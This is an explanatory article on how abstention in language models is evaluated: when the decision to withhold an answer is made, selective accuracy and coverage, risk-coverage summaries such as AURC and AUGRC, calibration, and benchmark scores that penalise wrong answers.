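# Evaluating abstention in language models: selective accuracy, and deciding before, during or after generation

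## What abstention is and when the decision is made

Abstention in language models means withholding an answer. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that continues text, and by default it replies to nearly anything a user types, even when its answer is wrong. In a system that can abstain, the model may instead write "I don't know", or software around the model may hold back what the model wrote. The two can look much alike to the user.

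Abstention is older than language models. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to research on classifiers with a "reject option", which sort items into categories but may decline doubtful ones. Declining is useful because a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where an answer the model has little confidence in usually does more harm than a refusal. But ordinary accuracy scores assume that every question gets an answer. When a system may decline, a weak model that answers only the easiest tenth of a test can be more accurate on the questions it answers than a strong model that answers everything. Evaluators therefore have to report both how much the system answered and how often those answers were right.

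*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a range of behaviours. A model can express abstention in five ways: by offering no assistance, disputing the question, setting out several views without choosing, answering cautiously with a warning, or giving no concrete answer because it lacks knowledge. It can also partly abstain, by first declining and then offering a guess. The survey classes ignoring the question or answering a different one as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. Abstentions are easy to count when outside software blocks the answer, but when the model declines in prose, researchers have to judge whether the reply contained an answer, using keyword searches, a second model or manual review.

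### From prompt to decision

In a simple abstaining system, the model receives a prompt, may write out intermediate steps (its reasoning trace), and then writes a final answer. A confidence estimator gives the item a score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score is below a threshold, the system abstains. Otherwise, the answer goes to the user. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, the system abstains when the score is 0.4.

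The fallback is what the system does after it abstains. It may only show a refusal message, or it may pass the question to a human expert or a more capable model. Wen and colleagues would like abstention to lead to a further exchange, in which the system asks the user for a missing detail or searches for more information.

The score and the threshold can both be internal to the model. Kumaran and colleagues borrow a two-stage account from research on human and animal decisions, in which a confidence signal is formed and then compared with a threshold, and ask whether language models carry out both stages unaided. In one experiment, they prompt the model to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question, rate its confidence, and give the answer only if the rating exceeds a stated threshold. In another, they add an option to abstain without stating a threshold. They then infer the model's own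 threshold from its choices, as the confidence level at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain.

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature zero when a model had one attempt at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred. At zero, all hundred attempts would have been the same.

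Activations are the numbers a model computes internally, layer by layer, as it processes each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts something about the model, in this case whether its answer will be right. To train one, researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, save the activations, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the classifier to predict the marks from the activations. The classifier can be very simple. The basic probe in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position at the end of the prompt. Davidov and colleagues use a two-layer network with roughly ten thousand parameters, compared with about 4 billion and 7 billion in the language models whose activations it takes as input.

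### One question at three moments

One problem in GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released, is to find how many clips Natalia sells in total if she sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The worked solution in the Hugging Face copy gives 24 for May and 72 in total. A model might double 48 instead of halving it and write that Natalia sold 96 clips in May, which would lead to a final answer of 144.

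A pre-generation method decides before any of this happens. It can use only the wording of the question and the activations that arise as the model processes it. A probe can turn those activations into a score. Or the system can ask the model "Can you correctly answer this question?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as in one of the methods that Davidov and colleagues test. The doubling error has not happened yet, so the score cannot depend on it. The score can express how often this model succeeds on this prompt. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) state in *CALIBER* that confidence before reasoning should match the share of attempts that end in a correct answer. If seven of ten sampled attempts at the clip question reach 72, the ideal score beforehand is 0.7 for all ten, including the three that fail. If the system abstains at this point, it has run only one pass over the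 prompt and a little extra computation for the score, and the model generates none of the solution.

A post-generation method waits until the model has written "144". It can then use the prompt, the whole trace, including the faulty line, and the final answer, and it scores only that answer. The ideal score is now 1 for each of the ten attempts that reached 72 and 0 for each that did not. The score can come from showing the model its own answer and asking how probable it is that the answer is correct. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the model gives an estimate twice, once before solving the problem and again with the finished reasoning in view. Other systems have a second model check the answer, or sample several answers and see whether they agree. Abstaining at this point keeps the 144 from the user but saves none of the computation used for the trace, and a second model or extra samples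 require more.

A mid-generation method can stop a partly written answer, based on the prompt and the trace so far. Some methods check once, at a preset position such as the twentieth token. The method that Davidov and colleagues propose checks at every token. A probe computes a score from the current activations, and generation halts the first time the score falls below the threshold. On the clip question, the score might start at 0.8 and drop to 0.3 after the line about 96 clips. The system would then have processed the prompt and generated only a couple of dozen tokens. If the score never falls below the threshold, the run takes as much compute as any complete answer, plus the probe's small calculation at each step.

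That running score estimates whether the final answer will be right, not whether the work so far is right. A model that has mistakenly written 96 may correct itself in the next line and finish at 72, the correct answer, while one that has correctly halved 48 may still make a mistake when adding.

None of these systems has access to the reference answer, 72, when it decides whether to abstain. Researchers use that answer to train an estimator and later to grade the results, but the score used for the decision has to come from the text and whatever the models compute from it.

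The literature does not use uniform terms for abstention methods. The terms pre-, mid- and post-generation refer strictly to when the decision is made. The survey by Wen and colleagues sorts methods into input-processing, in-processing and output-processing, which do not quite correspond to those stages. Its input-processing methods examine the query for ambiguity or harmful intent, whereas Davidov and colleagues use "input processing" for predicting from the prompt whether the model will succeed, a difference they point out themselves. The survey's in-processing category also includes methods that compare several finished answers, although this comparison can only happen after generation.

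### Three reasons to withhold an answer

The clip question is well posed and harmless, so the only reason to abstain is that a given model might get it wrong. Wen and colleagues group reasons to abstain by whether they come from the model, the query or human values.

When the reason for abstaining lies in the model, its answer is probably wrong. One example in the survey is a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, about whom a model may have learned little. He was a German film and theatre director, which anyone can look up. A different model might well answer correctly, so passing the question on makes sense.

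When the reason for abstaining lies in the query, a better model does not help. If the clip question left out the number 48, no skill at arithmetic would produce the total. The survey includes several kinds of query in this group. Some are incomplete, such as "What causes the symptoms?", and some ask about things no one can know, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050. Others come with a document that does not contain the answer or that contradicts what the model learned in training. The label "no answer" fits some of these only loosely, since an ambiguous question may have several good answers, one for each reading. In that case, asking the user to clarify may be the most useful fallback.

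Human values are a different kind of reason to abstain. A request for help in hurting someone may have a correct answer, and a capable model may be highly confident of it, but the reason to abstain is the harm the answer would do. Wen and colleagues include safety, privacy and fairness in this category, along with questions that treat the model as a person, such as whether it can promise to keep a secret. Those questions fit less neatly with the idea of harm.

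The three reasons for abstaining require different evidence. In the survey's scheme, a system rates answerability from the query alone and confidence from the query and the response together. It rates agreement with human values both ways, because a harmless prompt can still draw a harmful reply. The system abstains if any rating is zero and answers if all are at their maximum. In between, the designer chooses how to combine them. The ratings are separate because, as Wen and colleagues note, answerability and harm are difficult to express in terms of a model's confidence. A confidence score alone doesn't measure whether a correct answer would be dangerous. The mathematical experiments of Davidov and colleagues use only well-posed, safe questions, so every abstention in them is a prediction that the answer would have been wrong.

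### What counts as success

To grade an abstaining system, researchers need a rule that marks each output as a success or a failure. In mathematics, they judge the final answer. Each GSM8K solution ends with a bare number after a marker, which a program can compare with the model's answer. Cobbe and colleagues label solutions on this basis alone, and they acknowledge that some solutions with flawed reasoning reach the right number and are marked correct. A sound solution with a slip in its last line is also marked incorrect. The reference answers contain some errors too, but the dataset's makers estimate that under 2 percent of the problems have an error serious enough to break them. Davidov and colleagues also grade only the final answer, scoring it 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect.

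The other main task has no single correct answer like 72. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from English web pages and cut each in half. The model is given the first half and writes its own ending, and it succeeds if that ending is not toxic. Gehman and colleagues measure toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic detector that defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The detector returns a score that they treat as a probability, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity.

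Davidov and colleagues test abstention on prompts from this collection but use a different judge. They give Claude the whole sentence, both opening and continuation, and ask whether it is toxic, yes or no. The two rules can give different results for the same text, because under the second, a sentence that opens with an insult may be judged toxic whatever the model adds.

Either way, the label comes from a model. Gehman and colleagues cite findings that toxicity detectors give inflated scores to text that mentions a minority identity and to text in African American English. A "non-toxic" label is therefore less reliable than a label marking a sum as correct. Once the labels exist, the method is the same as for the clip question. Davidov and colleagues train the probe to predict "non-toxic" instead of "correct", and when its score falls below the threshold, the system outputs a fixed refusal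 instead of the continuation.

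## Selective accuracy, coverage and the curve that joins them

When a system may decline to answer, coverage is the share of items it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. A system that answers 50 out of 100 questions and gets 40 of them right has a coverage of 50 percent and a selective accuracy of 80 percent. Many papers instead report selective risk, the error rate among the answered items, which is 20 percent in this example. Base accuracy is the accuracy the same system would have if it answered every item.

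For n items, of which the system answers k and gets s right:

- coverage c = k / n
- selective accuracy S = s / k
- selective risk r = 1 − S

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the design with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest work on the reject option, and note that those papers dealt with cases where all the underlying probabilities are known. They define coverage and risk as above and call the relation between them the risk-coverage trade-off. They point out that a system can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting everything, and they construct a case in which a classifier must reject everything to guarantee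 zero errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the trade-off to image recognition. The user states an acceptable error rate, and the method finds a threshold that meets it. On ImageNet, a large photo-labelling test, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2 percent with 99.9 percent probability while answering for almost 60 percent of the images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The same two measures, error rate and coverage, apply unchanged to language models.

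### Ten answers ranked by confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions and a confidence estimator scores each answer. From the highest score to the lowest, the answers turn out to be right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. Six of the ten are right, so base accuracy is 60 percent. Each time the threshold drops past another score, the system gives one more answer:

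| Items answered | Latest answer | Selective accuracy | Selective risk | Wrong answers given, as a share of all ten | Share of withheld answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| 2 | right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | right | 100% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| 4 | wrong | 75% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | right | 80% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 83% | 17% | 10% | 75% |
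| 7 | wrong | 71% | 29% | 20% | 67% |
| 8 | right | 75% | 25% | 20% | 100% |
| 9 | wrong | 67% | 33% | 30% | 100% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 40% | none withheld |

Selective accuracy is 80 percent at half coverage and 100 percent at 30 percent coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, with one point for each threshold. The curve usually rises to the right, but it can dip. When this system goes from four answers to six, its selective accuracy increases from 75 to 83 percent because the fifth and sixth answers are both right.

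### What the withheld answers add

The system either gives or withholds each of the six right answers, so the two groups have to add up to the base accuracy:

base accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + abstention rate × accuracy of the withheld items

At half coverage, four of the five answers shown are right and two of the five withheld are right, so overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The identity assumes that the model's answers stay the same whether or not the system shows them. To use it, evaluators have to have the model complete every answer, including those a deployed system would have suppressed or never started.

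It puts a ceiling on selective accuracy. A selector does best when it withholds only wrong answers. The second term is then zero, and selective accuracy equals base accuracy divided by coverage, capped at 100 percent. With a base accuracy of 60 percent, no selector can reach 100 percent selective accuracy while answering more than 60 percent of the questions. At 80 percent coverage the ceiling is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 percent, and the ten-item system reaches it because the two answers it withholds are both wrong.

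Rearranging the identity gives the gain from abstaining. Write A for base accuracy and W for the accuracy of the withheld items:

S − A = (1 − c) / c × (A − W)

Abstention helps only if the withheld answers are worse than average. If a system withholds answers at random, W equals A on average and the expected gain is zero, however many answers it withholds. Random abstention can still make some scores look better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of the hallucination rate, by which they mean the number of wrong answers given divided by the total number of questions. Withholding at random lowers that rate "without improving a single decision".

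The precision of abstention, shown in the last column of the table, is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong, or 1 − W. Random abstention would on average achieve a precision equal to the base error rate, here 40 percent. At half coverage the precision is 60 percent, so the selector does better than chance, though two of its five abstentions withheld a right answer. Precision and selective accuracy can give quite different impressions of the same system. When only one answer is given, selective accuracy is perfect but precision is 44 percent, barely above chance, because nearly all the right answers are withheld.

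A system can also abstain the right number of times on the wrong questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide before answering whether to solve a mathematics problem itself or hand it to a stronger system. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of five sampled attempts was right. One trained version chose to attempt 82.4 percent of the problems and could solve 81.8 percent, but only 79.0 percent of its decisions were correct. It would have done better by attempting every problem, which would have been the correct decision 81.8 percent of the time. A version trained with a different method made the correct decision 87.8 percent of the time.

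### How selective accuracy misleads

Selective accuracy does not measure the harm caused by abstaining. At 30 percent coverage, the ten-item system gets every answer right but leaves seven out of ten people without one. If a human expert takes over within a minute, those seven may hardly notice, but if the system simply refuses, they get nothing. Selective accuracy is the same in both cases. It also counts all errors equally. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical selective risk at every coverage even though one makes more harmful mistakes. Scores that assign penalties to errors and abstentions are meant to address these problems.

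High selective accuracy can come from a model that answers well or from good choices about when to abstain, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two. The ten-item system reaches 80 percent at half coverage because its confidence estimator ranks a mediocre model's better answers highest. A model with a base accuracy of 80 percent that abstained by coin flip would, on average, get the same result. The distinction affects how to improve each system, since the first could gain from a stronger model and the second from almost any confidence estimator.

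The ambiguity grows as coverage falls. Zhang and colleagues describe two hypothetical models, one that answers 5 percent of questions and gets 99 percent of those right, and another that answers 80 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. By the identity above, the second model's base accuracy must lie between 72 and 92 percent. The first model's could be anywhere from about 5 percent to almost 100 percent, because we don't know how it would have done on the 95 percent of questions it didn't answer.

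High abstention also leaves few answers to count. If a system gets three right out of three, the 95 percent confidence interval for its selective accuracy (by the exact binomial method) runs from 29 to 100 percent. The interval can be wide even on a test of a thousand questions. If a system answers 5 percent of them and gets 48 of the 50 right, its selective accuracy is 96 percent, with an interval from about 86 to 99.5 percent. The same 96 percent on all thousand questions would have an interval from about 95 to 97 percent. Even 50 right out of 50 is compatible with a true selective accuracy of 93 percent. Claims of near-perfect accuracy at very low coverage therefore need very large tests. They are also less trustworthy if the researchers chose the coverage after looking at the results, as one would by picking the 30 percent row from the table because it ends just before the first mistake.

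### One number for the whole curve

Because results at a single threshold can be misleading, researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds. The three common summaries measure different things, and researchers disagree about which to use.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten-item example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answer in fourth place has three right answers above it, the one in seventh place has five, and the last two have six each. That makes 20 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a tied pair counts as half a correctly ordered one.

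AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, not base accuracy, so it can rise when the model gets worse. Suppose the eighth answer, the least confident of the right ones, becomes wrong. Base accuracy falls to 50 percent, and selective accuracy is unchanged up to seven answers and lower from eight onward. Yet AUROC rises to 23/25, or 0.92, because the eighth answer no longer counts as a right answer ranked below two wrong ones.

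Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, did the same thing to a real image classifier. Among its predictions on 10,000 pictures, they turned the 300 least confident correct ones into errors. Accuracy dropped from 95.3 to 92.3 percent, while AUROC rose from 93.7 to 98.1 percent. They warn against tuning a system for AUROC because doing so could make it less accurate.

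They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. AURC is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. In the example, it is the mean of the ten values in the selective risk column, about 0.189. A random ordering would average 0.40, the base error rate. Making the eighth answer wrong raises AURC to 0.222, as it should. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the risk of a system whose target coverage is picked uniformly at random, though deployed systems don't choose their coverage this way.

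AURC also has a problem, because it depends on base accuracy as well as on how the confidence scores rank the answers. Gu and Hopkins described this problem for language tasks in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2023). They use a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots selective accuracy against the share of right answers that the model accepts, and say that risk-coverage curves have much the same drawbacks. In their example, one model gets six of ten items right and another gets nine, and their confidence scores earn nearly the same area, about 0.86. Random scores would average 0.64 for the weaker model and 0.91 for the stronger one. The weaker model's confidence scores are therefore better than chance and the stronger model's are worse, which the areas alone don't show.

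Their remedy, which they call refinement, is one minus the fraction of pairs of a right and a wrong answer that are wrongly ordered. The two estimators each misorder seven pairs, but out of 24 for the first and nine for the second, so their refinement is 0.71 and 0.22 respectively. Without ties, refinement equals AUROC, and for the ten ranked answers above it is again 20/24.

Gu and Hopkins want the measure to exclude base accuracy, while Ding and colleagues want it included. I think the two positions are compatible once it is clear what is being tested.

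AUROC can be used to judge a confidence estimator on a fixed set of answers, but judging a whole system, including its answers, requires a measure that depends on base accuracy. Gu and Hopkins advise reporting both kinds of measure when a training method may change the answers as well as the confidence scores. Their experiments cover six text classification tasks with BERT, an older language model, and do not include text generation.

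### The dispute over confident errors

AURC also gives errors very unequal weights. A wrong answer at rank j enters the selective risk at every coverage from j onwards, and it adds 1/k to the risk when the system gives k answers. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

(1/n) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n)

In the ten-item example, the error in fourth place contributes 0.110 to the score, or 58 percent of it, and the other three errors together contribute 0.079. An error in first place would have contributed 0.293, which is 29 times as much as one in last place.

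Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this weighting excessive and attribute it to using selective risk for a purpose it does not suit. Selective risk is the chance that an answer is wrong given that the system has accepted it, which is what a patient who has just received a diagnosis wants to know. For a comparison across all thresholds, they argue, the relevant quantity is the chance that an item from the whole stream gets a wrong answer, before anyone knows whether the system will accept it. They call this the generalised risk, and it equals the number of wrong answers given divided by the number of all items, as in the fifth column of the table.

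Averaging that column gives the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC, which is 0.14 in the example. An error at rank j now contributes (n − j + 1) / n², so its weight falls in even steps: 0.07 for the error in fourth place, then 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. For large samples there is a formula that separates the two ingredients:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × A × (1 − A) + ½ × (1 − A)²

The second term is the score of a perfect ordering, and the first is the penalty for misordered pairs. Better ordering or better base accuracy always lowers the total. (On the ten items the formula gives 0.12. The remaining 0.02 comes from averaging over ten steps instead of a continuous curve, and it shrinks as the test grows.)

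The measures differ if the errors move from ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10 to ranks 3, 8, 9 and 10. One error rises a place and another drops one. AUROC stays at 20/24 and AUGRC at 0.14, but AURC worsens from 0.189 to 0.208.

On real data, the effect can change which method ranks higher. Traub and colleagues compared two confidence methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and AURC gave the better score to the one with lower accuracy and worse ordering. The other method had made 446 errors, and a handful of very confident ones had raised its AURC. When they inspected such errors, they found ambiguous images and wrong labels. Among 13 confidence methods, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six image datasets.

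The finding about labels ought to worry anyone testing language models, because a strong model may be confidently right on a question whose reference answer is wrong, and AURC would penalise it most heavily for that item. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) provides some direct evidence from language. It studied systems that label spans of text and found that the order of the most confident items dominated excess AURC, which is the observed AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ordering (0.189 − 0.113 = 0.076 in the ten-item example).

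No direct rebuttal has settled the matter. The closest thing to a reply is *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024), which cites the criticism but keeps AURC. It shows that finite-sample estimates of AURC are biased but converge on the true value as the sample grows. This addresses the reliability of the estimates but doesn't change how AURC weights errors. Under the paper's formula, an error with higher confidence than a fraction G of all items has weight −ln(1 − G), so an error at the 99th percentile of confidence counts 6.6 times as much as one at the median, compared with about twice as much under AUGRC.

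Whether that is too much depends on the intended use. If a system will answer only the few percent of questions it is most confident about, a mistake among them is serious, and a measure that gives it little weight would be a poor guide. But for a system that will answer most questions, AURC puts much of its weight on coverages that will never occur. Both measures are in use. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes AURC as a popular summary, while *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports AUGRC. The case for AUGRC seems stronger for general benchmarking, though the ranking changes that support it come from image classifiers.

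### Calibration is a separate property

All the measures so far use only the order of the scores, whereas calibration concerns their values. An estimator is calibrated if its scores match how often the answers are correct, so about 80 percent of answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Evaluators sort the answers into bins by score and find the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose the ten answers score 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62. With two bins of five, the upper bin has an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the lower bin has an average score of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.40. The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20.

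Subtracting 0.1 from each of the top five scores and 0.3 from each of the bottom five closes both gaps and brings the calibration error to zero. The order of the answers doesn't change, so selective accuracy at half coverage is still 80 percent. Any monotone rescaling, meaning one that keeps higher scores higher, leaves selective accuracy, AUROC, AURC and AUGRC unchanged.

Recalibration does change the effect of a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.8 lets through five answers with the original scores and three with the corrected scores, which raises selective accuracy from 80 to 100 percent. An evaluator who compared the two versions at the same threshold might credit the recalibration with better selection, when it only lowered the coverage.

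Good calibration does not guarantee useful selection. An estimator that gives every answer a score of 0.6 has no calibration error on this test, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that a score can rank answers almost optimally while its values are poorly calibrated, and uses AURC as its main measure for that reason.

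Expected calibration error can also hide large local errors, since it averages within bins. In the image classifier that Ding and colleagues examined, average confidence and accuracy differed by only about 2 percentage points for scores between 0.9 and 1, but accuracy was just 50 percent for scores between 0.90 and 0.91. Most scores in the bin were above 0.98, where the classifier did well, so they dominated the average. A system with its threshold at 0.9 would have accepted the lower-scoring predictions even though half were wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) instead uses a measure closer to how a selective system is used. It sets a series of target risks, tunes the threshold for each, and records how far the risk on test data lands from the target.

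### Comparing systems at matched coverage

The safest way to compare two abstaining systems is at matched coverage, with both answering the same share of the same questions. Suppose a second model, which has learned to decline on its own, answers four of the ten questions and gets three right. Its selective accuracy of 75 percent is higher than the ranked system's base accuracy of 60 percent but lower than that system's 80 percent at half coverage. Neither comparison is fair, because the coverage differs. At 40 percent coverage, the ranked system also gets three out of four right, so the two are equally accurate.

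A model that decides for itself whether to answer usually has only one coverage, so it gives a single point where a confidence score gives a whole curve. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues move the scored system's threshold until its coverage equals the other model's, then compare the risks. In their hypothetical pair, one model answers 5 percent of questions with 99 percent accuracy, and the other answers 80 percent with 90 percent accuracy. The first has the lower hallucination rate, 0.05 percent of all questions against 8 percent, while the second answers more questions correctly, 72 percent against 4.95 percent. Neither score shows that the second model might also reach 99 percent accuracy if it answered only the 5 percent of questions it was most confident about.

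Comparing two systems at the same coverage removes the advantage of abstaining more often, but the result still depends on both how good the answers are and how well each system selects among them. If both systems select from the same set of answers, any difference must come from the selectors. Otherwise the comparison is between whole systems, and Zhang and colleagues split the difference in risk into an answering part and a distinguishing part.

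Matching coverage exactly is sometimes impossible. A model that states its confidence in round numbers may give "90 percent" to a third of its answers, and no threshold can separate them. Evaluators can break such ties at random and average over many draws, which at least avoids favouring the answers that come first in the file. Two risk-coverage curves can also cross, so that one system is better at 30 percent coverage and the other at 80. A comparison at one coverage is then enough only for readers who intend to run the system at that coverage. Other readers need the full curves, with confidence intervals, which widen towards the low-coverage end.

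## Single scores that reward or penalise abstaining

Public leaderboards usually rank models by a single number, which can't show a whole risk-coverage curve. That number has to put right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on a common scale. As Zhang and colleagues point out, any such score gives abstention a value, whether or not the designers chose it deliberately. Overall accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. The hallucination rate, which they define as wrong answers divided by all questions, scores it the same as a right answer. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate scores it halfway between a right answer and a wrong one.

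### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)k points on average. That is better than abstaining when

p > k / (1 + k)

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. To set it at a chosen level t, the designer makes a wrong answer cost t / (1 − t), because k / (1 + k) then equals t. The ten ranked answers from the previous section show how the cost changes the best policy:

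| Cost of a wrong answer | Break-even confidence | Best possible score | Answers given to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 8, 9 or 10 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 5.33 | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 6 or 8 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 3 | 3 |

If a score doesn't penalise wrong answers, guessing is better than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and an abstention earns nothing. Deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer lowers the average for a blind guess to zero, the same as for abstaining.

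Some scores also give points for abstaining, and *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that covers these too. Let R be what a system gains by giving a right answer instead of withholding it, and W what it gains by withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it. The break-even confidence is W / (R + W). Under overall accuracy, W is zero, so a system does best by always answering. Under the hallucination rate, R is zero, so it does best by never answering. Under accuracy minus hallucination rate, R and W are equal, so the break-even confidence is 50 percent.

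A model can apply the rule only if it has the penalty and an accurate estimate of its own chance of being right. A model that is 90 percent confident in answers that are right half the time will keep answering when a wrong answer loses 3 points, and will lose a point per question on average. A low score under a penalty can therefore come from missing knowledge, overconfidence, or a prompt that didn't mention the penalty.

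### One pair of models under three scores

The two hypothetical models from the previous section show how much depends on the weights:

| | Answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly | Answers 80% of questions, 90% of them correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 4.90 | 64 |

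The second model scores better on accuracy and on the difference, while the first has the lower hallucination rate. A larger penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking given by the difference. The two models tie when a wrong answer loses about 8.4 points, which corresponds to a break-even confidence of 89 percent, and the first, more cautious model scores higher when the penalty is larger than that.

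Even so, the table doesn't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The second model withheld 20 percent of its answers, and its scores would be 72, 8 and 64 whether those answers were all wrong, making every abstention a good decision, or all right, making every abstention a mistake. Evaluators therefore need to compare such models at matched coverage.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

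Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models, like students facing hard exam questions, keep guessing because guessing improves their score on most tests. In their account, a model that can't tell false statements from facts will produce some false ones for purely statistical reasons, even before anyone trains it to be an assistant. The problem persists because developers optimise models to do well on those tests.

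They propose changing the scoring of the established benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. They do not think additional hallucination tests would be enough, because a model that abstained more often might do well on a new test but would lose points on all the old ones. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

The incentive to guess is hard to dispute, since it follows from the break-even rule with a penalty of zero. It is less certain how much of models' guessing it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that the vast majority of evaluations grade answers as right or wrong, but describes a second pressure to guess, which comes from training models on human ratings. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and new scoring rules for benchmarks would not change that preference.

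Models may also not respond to incentives as the arithmetic predicts. When Zhang and colleagues retrained an abstaining model with different rewards for abstention, the share of questions it answered barely changed. That result concerns one training method, and developers have other ways to make a model more cautious, but it suggests that a model may not adopt the threshold set by a benchmark.

A penalty for guessing does not suit every test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch article for a benchmark that penalises guesses, makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while someone who asks for a date or a legal rule often has no such check. I think this is a good reason to vary the penalty between benchmarks, but not to set it to zero on tests of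 factual knowledge.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0, so the overall score, from −100 to 100, is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

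The break-even confidence is 50 percent. At the launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

Artificial Analysis also reports a separate "hallucination rate", which differs from the one Zhang and colleagues use. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

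wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. If a model gets 60 questions right and 30 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 30/40, or 75 percent, although only a third of the answers it gave were wrong. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 30/39, or 77 percent.

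The definition is easy to misread. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a newsletter article, describes the rate as a share of total answers, but reports a model with 54 percent accuracy and an 88 percent hallucination rate. These figures can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100 percent. Under the actual definition, the model got about 40 percent of all questions wrong.

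A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1 percent.

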